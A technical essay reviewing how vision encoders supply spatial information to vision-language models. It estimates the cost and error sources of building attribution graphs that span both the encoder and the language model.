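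Images would make the calculation larger. With 50 active features on each side, one head has 2,500 feature pairs for one text position and one image token, and 640,000 for all 256 image tokens in Gemma 3. The softmax also makes a score hard to interpret alone, because the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores. If one image token scores 3 and the other 255 score 0, it receives 7.3% of the attention on the image, but if all of them score 3, it receives 0.4%. Many models also encode a token's position in its queries and keys separately from the residual stream, so features alone may not explain why a head attends to one part of a picture.

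The graph still starts at the projected image tokens after the scores are divided. In the language model's first layer, the key at an image position comes directly from the projected image token. If a head in that layer attends to the bus because of something the encoder put into that token, the explanation ends at the same constants as before.

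## What does the vision encoder compute that such a graph cannot show?

The vision encoder works out much of a picture's spatial layout, such as which object is on the left, before the language model starts. A graph that begins at the projected image tokens has this layout in its starting values, so it can show how the language model uses the layout but not where an error in the layout arose.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. They studied how five models (Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B) find an object from its position next to another one.

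### Order first, then colour

In the simplest task, three coloured squares are arranged in a row or a column, and the model completes a sentence about the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Cui and colleagues patched the residual stream at the last position between two runs that differed in both the colours and the direction in the question.

Suppose the squares in the first picture are red, green and blue, and the question asks for the one on the left. In the other run, the question asks for the square on the right, which is black. If the patched vector contains a place in the order, the model should answer "blue" in the first run, since that is the colour of the third square in the first picture, but if the vector contains a colour, the model should answer "black".

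In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from zero, patching had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model answered with the colour at the other run's place in the order ("blue"), and from layer 23 it answered with the other run's colour ("black"). The last position therefore receives a place in the order first, then uses it to find the colour. All five models showed the same three phases, and Gandikota and colleagues found a similar sequence in Qwen3-VL-8B, first a location and then a letter.

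This experiment doesn't show where the order comes from. The language model could infer it from the positions of the image tokens in the input, or the encoder could supply it.

### Layout in the background tokens

To separate these possibilities, Cui and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the image tokens as they left the connector. The classifiers had to predict whether an object was first, second or third from the tokens over it. After training on 90 images, they were almost perfect on 30 new ones.

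They then applied the same classifiers to the background tokens. When the squares were in a row, the tokens above and below each square mostly got the same label as the square, so the labels formed vertical strips. Background tokens therefore contain information about the order of the objects.

To test whether the model uses this information, Cui and colleagues swapped tokens between pictures. They replaced the tokens from the left side of the first picture with those from the right side of a second one, and the tokens from the first picture's right side with those from the second's left. They chose the second picture so that the colours stayed in place. In the example, there is still a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, but the red square's tokens come from a picture in which it was on the right. If the model relies on the order encoded in these tokens, it should now answer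 "blue".

Swapping the tokens over both the squares and their background strips reliably changed the answer, but swapping only those over the squares did not. The combined swap worked both at the projected tokens and in the language model's residual streams up to about layer 23. The answer position takes in the colour at around the same layer, which fits the direct pathway. Results were similar with realistic backgrounds and with joined photographs.

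Grouping an object's tokens with their immediate neighbours may be enough for a graph about naming, but a graph about order also needs the background strips. It could contain an edge from a background token to a feature for "left", but it would not explain why the token for a plain white patch contains "left".

### From coordinates to order

How the encoder represents position explains part of this. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at its input. A classifier at its first layer already identified the squares perfectly, and the strips were present too. Qwen2-VL's encoder supplies positions only inside its attention layers. Its classifier was at chance (29%) at the first layer, then reached 91% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10.

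The early strips in Gemma 3 can only contain coordinates, since the patches have not yet exchanged any information. Order is different, because a square is "first" only in relation to the others. To tell the two apart, Cui and colleagues used two layouts, one shifted to the left and one to the right. The same spot held the third square in one layout and the first square in the other, so a classifier that had only coordinates would have to guess there. Its expected accuracy over the three squares would be

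(1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 83%

Gemma 3's encoder starts close to this figure, with 81% at the first layer, and reaches 99% at layer 10. Qwen2-VL's goes from 23% to almost 100% over the same range. Both encoders therefore compare objects with one another well before the language model receives their output.

The coordinates are still represented. When Cui and colleagues swapped strips between the shifted layouts, the models gave substantial probability both to the answer that matched the order and to the one that matched the absolute position. The exception was Gemma 3 with the squares in a column, where swapping the projected tokens had no effect.

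### Strengthening the order in photographs

If failures on ordinary photographs come from a weak order signal, adding to that signal should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs from COCO, a large image dataset, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would give 25%. They then changed every image token:

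token → token + α · direction

The directions are those the classifiers learned, and α sets the strength, from 1 to 15. The table gives the percentage of failures that this corrected.

| How the strength was chosen | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each question | 54.5 | 40.2 |
| Best for each question, random directions | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| One value for all questions | 42.6 | 26.8 |
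| One value, chosen on other failures | 32–38 | 22–29 |

The first row is an upper limit, because picking the best strength for each question requires knowing the correct answer. Applying the change at a strength of 6 to all 440 questions raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9% in Qwen2-VL-2B but only from 52.7% to 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, where it made 18.5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

The directions influence spatial answers, since random directions had much less effect. But the formula adds the same vectors to every image token, so it does not increase the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Any benefit must come from how the language model processes the shifted tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish that the encoder's signal was too weak.

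Another result suggests that the signal was often strong enough. When Cui and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step, it corrected 65.3% of its failures and reached 75.2% overall. The image tokens hadn't changed, so in many of those cases the projected tokens must already have contained the layout. The same prompt made Gemma-3-4B perform worse.

### Can the language model do the encoder's work?

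Cui and colleagues also removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. The table shows accuracy before and after this change, in percent. Chance is 33%.

| Model | Squares | Other shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
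| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

Most of the results stayed above chance, so the language model can partly rebuild the order. After the removal, swapping only the tokens over the squares changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers at layers 11 to 20, though the same swap had not reliably changed them before. The language model seems to form its own version of the order in the tokens over the objects. This version contains relative order but hardly any absolute position.

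The drops may overstate how much the models depend on the encoder. All three replacement squares come from the middle of a picture, and the encoder includes absolute position in its vectors, so the language model receives three squares that all appear to be in the centre. Some of the loss may come from this false position information rather than from the missing order.

Pixtral-12B is an exception. Swapping strips changed its answers only at layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where swapping objects changed the answers after the removal. Its language model apparently computes the order mostly without the encoder. A graph that starts at the projected tokens could therefore cover most of this computation in Pixtral, but not in the Qwen models.

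In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the projected tokens at the input had no effect, but swapping the residual streams from layer 1 onward did. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the later entry points that DeepStack adds for image information. Du and colleagues found that the main entry point decided Qwen3-VL's answers about colour, so the importance of an entry point seems to depend on the question. A graph of this model needs the later entry points as separate inputs, even if it leaves out the encoder.

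The language model can also take over some of the encoder's work in recognising parts of objects. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 and two related models, using 567 photographs of animals and people in which 2,840 parts, such as ears and tails, were outlined. A part is often hard to recognise without the rest of the body, so its patches need information from their surroundings.

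They applied the logit lens to the image tokens over each part and noted how high the part's name ranked among all words:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

A score of 1 means first place. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.8 means about eighth place and 0.5 about 179th. Each part received the score of the highest-scoring token over it. Without intervention, the models averaged at least 0.8.

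Takishita and colleagues then used attention knockout to cut the part's patches off from the rest of the picture, in the encoder, in the language model or in both:

- With the cut only in the language model, scores fell slightly. The encoder had already supplied most of the context.
- With the cut in both, scores fell sharply.
- With the cut only in the encoder, scores in LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered most of the way over the layers of the language model. The 7-billion-parameter models recovered less.

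How much the language model can recover depends on which encoder layers lose the context. When Takishita and colleagues removed it from only the last 6 of CLIP's 24 layers, LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered fully, but at slightly later layers of the language model than usual. Removing it from the last 18 was almost as harmful as removing it from all 24. The language model can therefore do what the encoder's last layers normally do with context, but not everything the earlier layers do. The causal mask among the image tokens may limit what it can rebuild.

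This study measured which words the image tokens resemble, without having the models answer questions. A part's name could rank lower without affecting an answer, or rank highly without the text positions using it. Still, Cui and colleagues found the same kind of backup when they tested answers.

Contextual processing can therefore shift from the vision encoder to the language model. A graph of a normal run would show little contextual processing of the ear in LLaVA's language model, because CLIP has already done it. With a damaged encoder, much of that processing would appear inside the language model, but the graph of the normal run cannot show that the language model is able to do it.

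### Projected tokens and the features of the language model

The projected tokens may contain the right information in a form that the language model's features describe poorly. To test this, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a single trained matrix (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). Because the language model was unchanged, they could use existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B to check how well features learned from text described the image tokens.

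They compared image and text tokens at each of the 26 layers in three ways:

- the reconstruction error, the squared distance between a token's vector and the autoencoder's version of it
- the share of features that were active
- whether the description of any of the three most active features matched something in the picture, as judged by GPT-4o

All three measures settled at around layer 18, or 69% of the depth. In earlier layers, the text features described the image tokens poorly. This agrees with Neo and colleagues, who found that image tokens resemble words mostly in late layers.

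Because of this large reconstruction error, an attribution graph built with features learned from text would leave much of the early image information in error nodes. Yang and colleagues avoided some of this by including images when they trained their transcoders. The information may still be present despite the error, since text positions in other models take in most image information well before this depth.

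The result may not fully apply to models such as LLaVA-1.5, whose language model adapts to images during training. Venhoff and colleagues' model also scores lower on GQA (39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B), perhaps partly because its language model could not adapt.

### Information that the language model receives but does not use

A model can also fail when its encoder has captured the information needed to answer. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared models' answers with a direct readout of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The answers were much less accurate than the readouts and often close to chance.

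Fu and colleagues then applied the readout at every layer of the models and found it about as accurate as on the encoder itself, so the information was not lost after the encoder. Training a few extra input vectors in place of a better prompt helped only a little. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, fine-tuning the language model helped most. They conclude that the language model fails to use information available in its own layers.

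Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that this gap depends on whether the thing in the picture has a name. A model had to match a marked point in one picture to one of four labelled points in another. The readout compared the vector at the first point with the vectors at the four labelled points and chose the most similar, without using language. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent, where chance is 25%.

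| What the model had to match | Best answer | Readout inside the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with names, such as a pedal | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without names | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random curves | 57.1 | 86.1 |

When the model reasoned step by step about the random curves, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions. Teaching models arbitrary names for the curves closed much of the gap, and training them directly on the matching task worked even better.

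The readout has two advantages over the model. Shahgir and colleagues give it the locations of the marked points, while the model must first find the labels in the picture. They also report the readout's results from its best layer. But these advantages apply to named and unnamed things alike, so they don't explain why the gap is so much larger for the unnamed ones.

Information is not always preserved this well. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* tested three models on simple scatter plots. Linear classifiers perfectly read the coordinates of every point from the encoder vectors that feed the language model. The classifiers were less accurate inside the language models, and in LLaVA-OneVision-7B accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover. The language model may have lost the coordinates, or it may store them in a form that a linear classifier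 cannot read.

For failures of this kind, a graph that starts at the projected tokens covers the right part of the model, because those tokens already contain the information. The researcher still needs the encoder readout to know that the information is there.

### Patching inside the encoder

The scatter plot study used patching as well as classifiers, swapping encoder vectors between pairs of plots. At the first layer, replacing only the vectors over the data points always changed the answer to that of the other plot. This was inevitable because the image patches had not yet exchanged any information, so the swap was the same as changing the picture.

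In deeper layers, swapping the data points alone worked less often, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping only the points or only the rest of it. The information had spread across the picture, as in Cui and colleagues' strips. Encoder nodes that follow a single patch from layer to layer would therefore miss more and more of it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both methods on a vision transformer they had trained to count objects. It has 12 layers and gives its answer from a separate summary vector, the CLS token. In one experiment, they took the vector at an object's position in a picture with two objects and used it to replace the vector at that position in a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. The position held the same object in both pictures, so the vector must have contained something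 about the rest of the scene.

Linear classifiers could recover only a little about the count from these vectors. In the last layers, the classifiers recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching the object vectors there had no effect. Similarly, classifiers could read the count from the CLS token in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

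The late object vectors have no effect because Huang and Chang's network answers from the CLS token alone. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector receives the patch vectors, so information that is useless in their network could matter there. An encoder graph for a vision-language model therefore has to end at the vectors the connector receives, and results from image classifiers don't show which of those vectors matter.

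### Why the connector scores highest

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, patched components of both the encoder and the connector. They used 672 pairs of pictures that differed in the colour or size of an object, and measured how far each component restored the model's preference for the correct answer. The component that joins the two networks had the highest score in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and a BLIP model. In LLaVA this is the connector, and in BLIP it is the cross-attention. (They call BLIP's component a Q-Former, but only BLIP-2 has one.)

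LLaVA's connector would get a high score whatever it computed. The model works in three steps:

z = encoder(image)

h = connector(z)

answer = language model(h, question)

If two runs differ only in the picture, everything that differs must pass through h. Replacing all of h is therefore equivalent to replacing the picture, so

recovery = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 1

A connector that merely copied its input would also score 1. A single attention or MLP layer in the encoder usually scores lower, because the residual stream carries other information past it. Elluru and colleagues calculated these scores for one token at a time, so individual values can be below 1, but the connector still has an advantage over single encoder layers. The argument does not hold for Qwen3-VL's main connector, since DeepStack gives image information other routes into the language model.

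The same effect seems to explain their second experiment, which looked for components that make LLaVA-1.6-13B refuse harmful requests. The connector again came first, with an average recovery of 0.461, just ahead of two attention layers in the language model with 0.442 and 0.439. Their benchmark has 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, of which 226 differ only in the text and 194 only in the picture. Patching the connector must have no effect on the text pairs, where its output is the same in both runs, and must restore everything on the image pairs. The expected average is therefore

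(226 × 0 + 194 × 1) / 420 = 0.462

This is almost exactly the reported score. The connector therefore probably ranks first because of the share of image pairs in the benchmark, so its rank is not evidence of a special role in refusals.

Removing weights gave a very different ranking. The uncompressed model gave coherent refusals to 39.0% of the harmful requests. When Elluru and colleagues removed half of the connector's weights, that figure fell to 35.8%, compared with about 32.6% when they removed half of the weights in random sets of 30 components. The comparison is uneven because it sets one component against 30, and the weights they removed were the half with the least influence. Removing the connector entirely would still leave the model unable to receive image information.

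Comparing the information before and after the connector is a more informative test of it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) did this in small versions of LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5, using questions about two circles and about how often two lines cross. Linear classifiers reached at least 99.47% accuracy on both sides of the connector, so in these models the connector passed on the information and the failure came later.

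### The six-fingered hand

Gemma 3 counted five fingers on a hand with six. Yang and colleagues suggested that either the encoder was weak, which they thought more likely, or the language model did not use the evidence. Testing these explanations requires pairs of pictures that show the same hand with five and with six fingers.

The language-model explanation applies only if the projected tokens contain information about the extra finger. A classifier trained on those tokens could test this by distinguishing five-fingered from six-fingered hands in images it was not trained on. If it succeeds, a graph of the language model alone could show whether any feature responds to the extra finger, and whether features for an ordinary hand have more influence on the answer. If the error nodes carry most of the difference between the two pictures, the transcoders have not captured that difference, and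 the graph cannot show whether the language-model explanation is correct.

Testing the encoder explanation requires nodes before the projected tokens. If the classifier fails on the projected tokens, researchers can repeat the test on the encoder's layers and before and after the pooling step. A narrow gap between two fingers could be clear in the encoder's output and vanish when Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors. If the finger is present in an earlier encoder layer but missing from the last one, the loss happened inside the encoder.

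Ordinary patching is of little use here. The restoration score divides by the difference between the two runs in the probability of "six". If the model answers "five" for both pictures and gives "six" almost no probability in either run, that difference is close to zero. The researcher would instead have to measure how a patch in the encoder changes the projected tokens.

Another option is to freeze the encoder and connector and fine-tune only the language model to count fingers. If it then counts correctly on new hands, the projected tokens must already have contained enough information. If it fails, the tokens may lack that information, or the training may have been inadequate.

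The tokens could also represent the extra finger without representing the number six. Huang and Chang's network shows that a vision transformer can learn to count when trained to, but Gemma 3's encoder may supply only the outlines of the fingers. The language model would then have to count them, and a graph that starts at the projected tokens could show whether it does.

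## What would a graph over both the encoder and the language model cost?

For LLaVA-1.5, adding the vision encoder to a causal graph would less than double the number of nodes at image positions. For Gemma 3, it would multiply that number by about 14, because Gemma's encoder processes 4,096 patches and its language model processes 256 image tokens. For both models, finding out what the features mean would probably take more computing time than tracing a graph.

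These are estimates because, as of December 2026, no published graph appears to follow individual features through both networks. Yang and colleagues and Damianos and colleagues traced features only in Gemma-3-4B's language model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders only for CLIP's vision encoder and listed attention heads and multimodal language models as future work. Elluru and colleagues patched both the encoder and the connector, but they patched whole attention and MLP layers rather than features.

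### Counting nodes and edges

The number of nodes in an attribution graph depends on the number of sites (positions times layers) and on how many features are active at each.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 language-model layers. Its CLIP encoder has 24 layers, but LLaVA takes the patch vectors from the 23rd and does not use the last layer. The encoder has 577 positions because it also includes a summary position, which the patches can attend to before LLaVA discards it at the end. Gemma-3-4B has 34 language-model layers and 27 encoder layers. The table assumes 48 active features per site, the limit Yang and colleagues set for Gemma's language model.

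| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the language model | 576 × 32 = 18,432 | 256 × 34 = 8,704 |
| Sites in the encoder | 577 × 23 = 13,271 | 4,096 × 27 = 110,592 |
| Active features, language model only | 884,736 | 417,792 |
| Active features, both networks | 1,521,744 | 5,726,208 |
| Possible edges, language model only | 190 billion | 85 billion |
| Possible edges, both networks | 948 billion | 15.9 trillion |

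Including the encoder adds 72% more sites in LLaVA. In Gemma, the encoder has about 13 times as many sites as the language model. These counts leave out text positions, since a graph needs the same number of them with or without the encoder. The count of active features may also be too low for the encoder, since Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 128 per site in CLIP. At that setting, Gemma's encoder alone would have 14.2 million active features.

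Edges grow faster than nodes because every feature can contribute to many later ones. Image tokens in Gemma's language model can attend to one another in both directions, so the number of possible edges between them is

layer pairs × position pairs × feature pairs = (34 × 33 / 2) × 256² × 48² ≈ 85 billion

The same formula gives 13.6 trillion possible edges within the encoder, and another 2.2 trillion run from encoder features to language-model features. The full graph has 14 times as many nodes as the language-model graph alone and 187 times as many possible edges, roughly the square of 14. In LLaVA, the full graph has 1.7 times as many nodes and 5 times as many possible edges. The edge ratio exceeds the square of 1.7 because the causal mask removes about half of the edges between image tokens in the language model but none in the encoder.

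No one computes all of these edges, and a readable graph can include only a small fraction of the active features. Yang and colleagues capped their graphs at 7,500 feature nodes, which is at most 1.8% of the features active at Gemma's image positions. In a graph over both networks, the same cap would cover 0.13% of the active features.

### What the existing graphs cost

Yang and colleagues report their costs in hours on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU made by Nvidia.

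| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders, once | 8 GPUs for about 60 hours, or 480 GPU-hours |
| Making heat maps for 28,000 images, once | 2 GPU-hours and 2 terabytes of storage |
| Computing a graph for one simple question | 20 minutes on one GPU |
| Finding what activates about 1,000 features in a graph | 20 GPU-hours |

Interpreting the features in one graph therefore takes about 60 times as much computing as producing the graph, and people must still name and group the features. Yang and colleagues explain that images take more computing per useful example than text. A paragraph of text can supply hundreds of useful examples, but the 256 tokens of a simple image may reveal no more about a feature than a single word does. The encoder's 4,096 patches are likely to be even more repetitive.

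Training transcoders for the encoder would probably be cheaper than for the language model. With 64 features per dimension, the size of a transcoder grows with the square of the vector's width, which is 1,152 in Gemma's encoder and 2,560 in its language model. For the same number of training positions, the cost would be roughly

480 × (1,152 / 2,560)² × (27 / 34) ≈ 77 GPU-hours

Nobody has tested whether the same number of positions would be enough. Narrower transcoders save more compute. Damianos and colleagues used a quarter as many features and needed about 7 hours per layer on one A100 (an older GPU), or about 238 GPU-hours for all 34 layers.

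Having the language model describe encoder features takes less effort than other ways of labelling them. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, switch on one encoder feature and ask the model what it sees. The descriptions improved with larger language models and worked best when combined with the usual method of examining the images that most activate a feature.

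This kind of label also reflects how the language model uses the feature. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that features learned from the encoder alone do not show how the language model uses them. For example, a feature that responds to wheels in the encoder might mainly make the language model more likely to output the word "bus".

### Carrying an edge across the connector

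An edge from a feature s in the vision encoder to a feature t in the language model has the same form as one within the language model, except that the frozen computation in between has three parts:

edge(s → t) = a(s) · [ dec(s)ᵀ · J_encoder · J_connector · J_language · enc(t) ]

The middle part, J_connector, depends on the design of the model.

**A separate MLP for each patch.** LLaVA-1.5's connector has a nonlinear function called GELU between its two matrices, W₁ and W₂. A small change in direction d at patch p becomes

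d′ = W₂ · D(p) · W₁ · d

D(p) contains the slope of the GELU for each hidden unit at that patch. The contribution stays at the same position, but one encoder feature can produce different directions at different patches because the slopes differ. With the first LLaVA's single matrix, the direction was the same everywhere. (The formula that Elluru and colleagues give for LLaVA describes this older connector.)

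**Pooling.** Gemma 3 averages blocks of 16 patches and then applies a matrix W. Leaving aside normalisation, which attribution graphs freeze anyway, a direction d at one patch becomes

d′ = (1/16) · W · d

If a feature in the encoder's last layer has an activation of 4 at one patch, it has the same effect as if it had an activation of 0.25 at all 16 patches in a block. The language model's computation doesn't depend on which patch in the block the activation came from, so a graph can merge the last layer's 4,096 positions into 256 with little loss.

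**Cross-attention.** In BLIP-2's Q-Former, each output vector is a weighted sum over all the patches. With the attention weights frozen, a direction d at patch p reaches output q as

d′ = weight(q, p) · V · d

where V stands for the matrices that produce the values and the head's output. Every patch is connected to every output, so with 32 outputs it has 32 links into the language model instead of one. The Q-Former also has MLP layers, which would need their own transcoders.

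In Qwen3-VL, an edge is the sum over all the connectors that the source feature can reach, including those of DeepStack.

### Errors in the connector and the encoder

The pooling step and the single matrix are linear, so they add no error. The GELU in LLaVA-1.5's connector is nonlinear. For an input of 1, it outputs 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08. Multiplying the input by the slope gives 1.08, so the graph needs a constant of −0.24 to reach the correct output. A researcher could instead use the ratio 0.84 as the slope, which makes the contributions add up but no longer matches how the output responds to a small change. Training a transcoder for the connector would avoid this choice but add another reconstruction error.

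Either slope can mispredict the effect of a large change. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the input from 1 to −1. The GELU's output falls by 1.00, but the slope of 1.08 predicts a fall of 2.17. An edge across the connector can therefore overstate the effect of removing its source, even when the contributions add up exactly in the original run.

Inside the encoder, the transcoders are the main source of error. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced MLP layers in two 12-layer versions of CLIP with cross-layer transcoders and measured how often each model still classified images correctly among 100 classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for the transcoders that kept the 128 largest activations.

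| What the transcoders replaced | CLIP with 32-pixel patches | CLIP with 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| All layers, summary position only | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| Last five layers, all positions | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Last nine layers, all positions | 75.4 | 82.6 |
| All layers, all positions | 68.9 | 80.9 |

Errors at patch positions in early layers accumulate most. Ordinary transcoders did about as badly as cross-layer ones when they replaced everything, with 70.1% for the larger patches. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 14-pixel patches, which should help, but it uses nearly twice as many layers, so errors can accumulate over more of them.

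The accuracy in this test comes from the summary position, so it doesn't show whether the patch vectors would still be good enough for LLaVA's connector. A better test for a vision-language model would replace the encoder's MLP layers and then ask the model questions about the image.

Error nodes keep these errors from accumulating in an attribution graph, but the influence passing through those nodes remains unexplained. A path from an early encoder feature to the answer in Gemma can cross 60 layers, each of which may contribute an error node.

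### Ranking nodes by influence

Yang and colleagues added nodes to a graph until these accounted for 80% of the total influence on the answer, and edges until these accounted for 98%. *DifFRACT*, the study of the image generator FLUX.1, uses the same two thresholds and writes out the calculation. It first turns the edges into each node into shares:

share(i → j) = |edge(i → j)| / sum of the absolute values of all edges into j

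Each path from node i to the target contributes the product of the shares along it, and the influence of node i is the sum of these contributions. If a "red surface" feature has a 40% share in a "red vehicle" feature, which has a 50% share in the answer "red", this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the influence of "red surface".

The 80% refers to influence within the graph, so the remaining nodes don't necessarily explain 80% of the answer's probability. In *DifFRACT*, where the target is a single feature instead of an answer, features in the final graphs accounted for an average of 46% of an image feature's value before the ReLU, and error nodes accounted for another 30%. For text features, the figures were 84% and 3.5%. If encoder features in a vision-language model behave like FLUX.1's image features, much of the encoder part of the graph could be unexplained error.

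FLUX.1 processes images and text in two streams, and *DifFRACT* prunes each stream separately because a single threshold for both could remove whole layers from one of them. A graph over both the encoder and the language model would also need separate pruning for each.

### Merging positions and repeated features

A feature that is active at many positions produces many nodes. *DifFRACT* adds up the feature's contributions and replaces these nodes with one. The table shows the median size of 51 graphs for image features.

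| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate node for each position | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 |
| Positions merged, weak nodes and edges removed | 310 | 16,297 |

Most of the reduction in the first step came from merging error and input nodes, so merging may reduce the number of feature nodes much less. Each graph took about 40 minutes on one H100 and used up to 1,000 backward passes, each of which finds all the contributions to one feature. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 passes increased the final graph from 317 to 652 nodes, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

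Merging positions can hide opposite effects, just as grouping features can. A search that started from merged nodes would never find a feature whose contributions cancel across positions, so *DifFRACT* explores the graph position by position and merges only afterwards. It also keeps a map of where each feature was active, but the map does not show which contributions were positive and which were negative.

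Merging all positions would remove the spatial information that matters for questions about left and right. A graph could instead merge positions within regions, such as the object, its neighbours and each strip of background.

Cross-layer transcoders, which reduce repetition between layers, take a lot of resources to train because they need a decoder for every pair of source and target layers. Gemma would need 378 decoders for its 27-layer encoder and 595 for its 34-layer language model. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for a 16-layer text model with a billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100s. The training activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4.

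### Estimating effects from gradients

Graphs of whole attention heads and MLP layers are much smaller. CLIP has 16 heads per layer and LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 32, so a graph over both, with one node for the connector, has 23 × 17 + 32 × 33 + 1 = 1,448 nodes and about a million possible edges. Patching each edge separately would take about a million runs for one pair of inputs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a version of attribution patching that scores all the edges with three passes through the model.

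*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which extends edge-based graphs from language models to vision transformers, notes that estimating effects from gradients saves compute but reduces accuracy. Wulff and Cangelosi compared gradient estimates with full patching and found a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. When they reversed the directions in π0.5's instructions, the estimates for four layers were close to zero, but patching showed clear effects. Pruning by gradient would have removed those layers. Full patching should therefore be used to check a random sample of the rejected edges as well as the selected ones.

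### Opening the encoder in two steps

Many questions do not require all of the encoder. A researcher can start with the language model and trace back only from the image tokens that matter:

1. Build a graph of the language model and add up the influence of each image token.
2. Keep the most influential tokens, replace the others with average tokens, and check that the answer survives.
3. For each token kept, calculate the gradient of the answer's score with respect to its vector. This gives the direction in which a small change to the token would affect the answer most.
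4. Carry this direction back through the connector and find the encoder features that contribute to it.

The second step uses the real model because a graph with frozen attention can miss tokens that affect where the model attends.

Keeping only a few image tokens barely shrinks the encoder's part of the graph. Suppose that 20 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens remain. In the last encoder layer that LLaVA uses, only those 20 positions matter, but in the 22 layers below, any of the 577 positions can contribute through attention. This leaves 20 + 22 × 577 = 12,714 sites, only 4% fewer than before.

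The method mainly saves backward passes. It runs 20 through the encoder, one for each token, whereas a complete graph would have to continue the backward pass from every language-model feature into the encoder. In Gemma-3-4B, this would nearly triple the compute for each pass, because the encoder applies its 0.4 billion parameters at 4,096 positions, while the language model applies 3.2 billion at about 300.

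A single direction per token can mix several uses of that token. If the language model gets both the colour and the location of the bus from one token, the researcher needs a separate direction for each. The target for each direction is then a language-model feature instead of the answer.

### What pruning can remove by mistake

Keeping only the patches over the object in the question could leave out vectors that affect the output. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested this in *Where To Look?* by adding noise to pictures and restoring single vectors inside the vision encoder. In CLIP, a vector's effect on the match between picture and caption correlated at only 0.06 with how much its patch overlapped the object's bounding box. In six larger vision-language models, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09.

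The measure of overlap makes the mismatch look larger than it is. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch that lies wholly inside a box 20 times its size scores 0.05. One reported example of a misplaced token has an overlap of 0.049, so it could lie inside the box. But other influential tokens had no overlap, which is a good reason not to discard patches by location alone.

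Background patches can also hold information about the structure of a picture. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that, for diagrams in LLaVA-1.5-7B, classifiers did better on background patches than on patches at the diagram's nodes. In Qwen3-VL, they did better on the node patches. The classifiers alone do not show that the models use this information, whereas Cui and colleagues' swaps did show this for the order of objects.

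Such information can be spread so thinly across image tokens that pruning thresholds remove it. Suppose that 16 image tokens over an object contribute 0.05 each and the other 560 contribute 0.001 each. The background supplies 0.56 of the 1.36 total, or 41%, but a cutoff of 0.01 per token would delete every background token. Keeping 80% of the total would retain 288 background tokens, chosen almost arbitrarily. Merging the background into one node before pruning keeps its whole contribution and adds only one node.

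A pruned graph can also leave out backup mechanisms, such as the language model's own way of working out the order of objects. The two tests used for groups of attention heads would reveal such a gap here too. One keeps only the chosen components on, and the other turns only those off.

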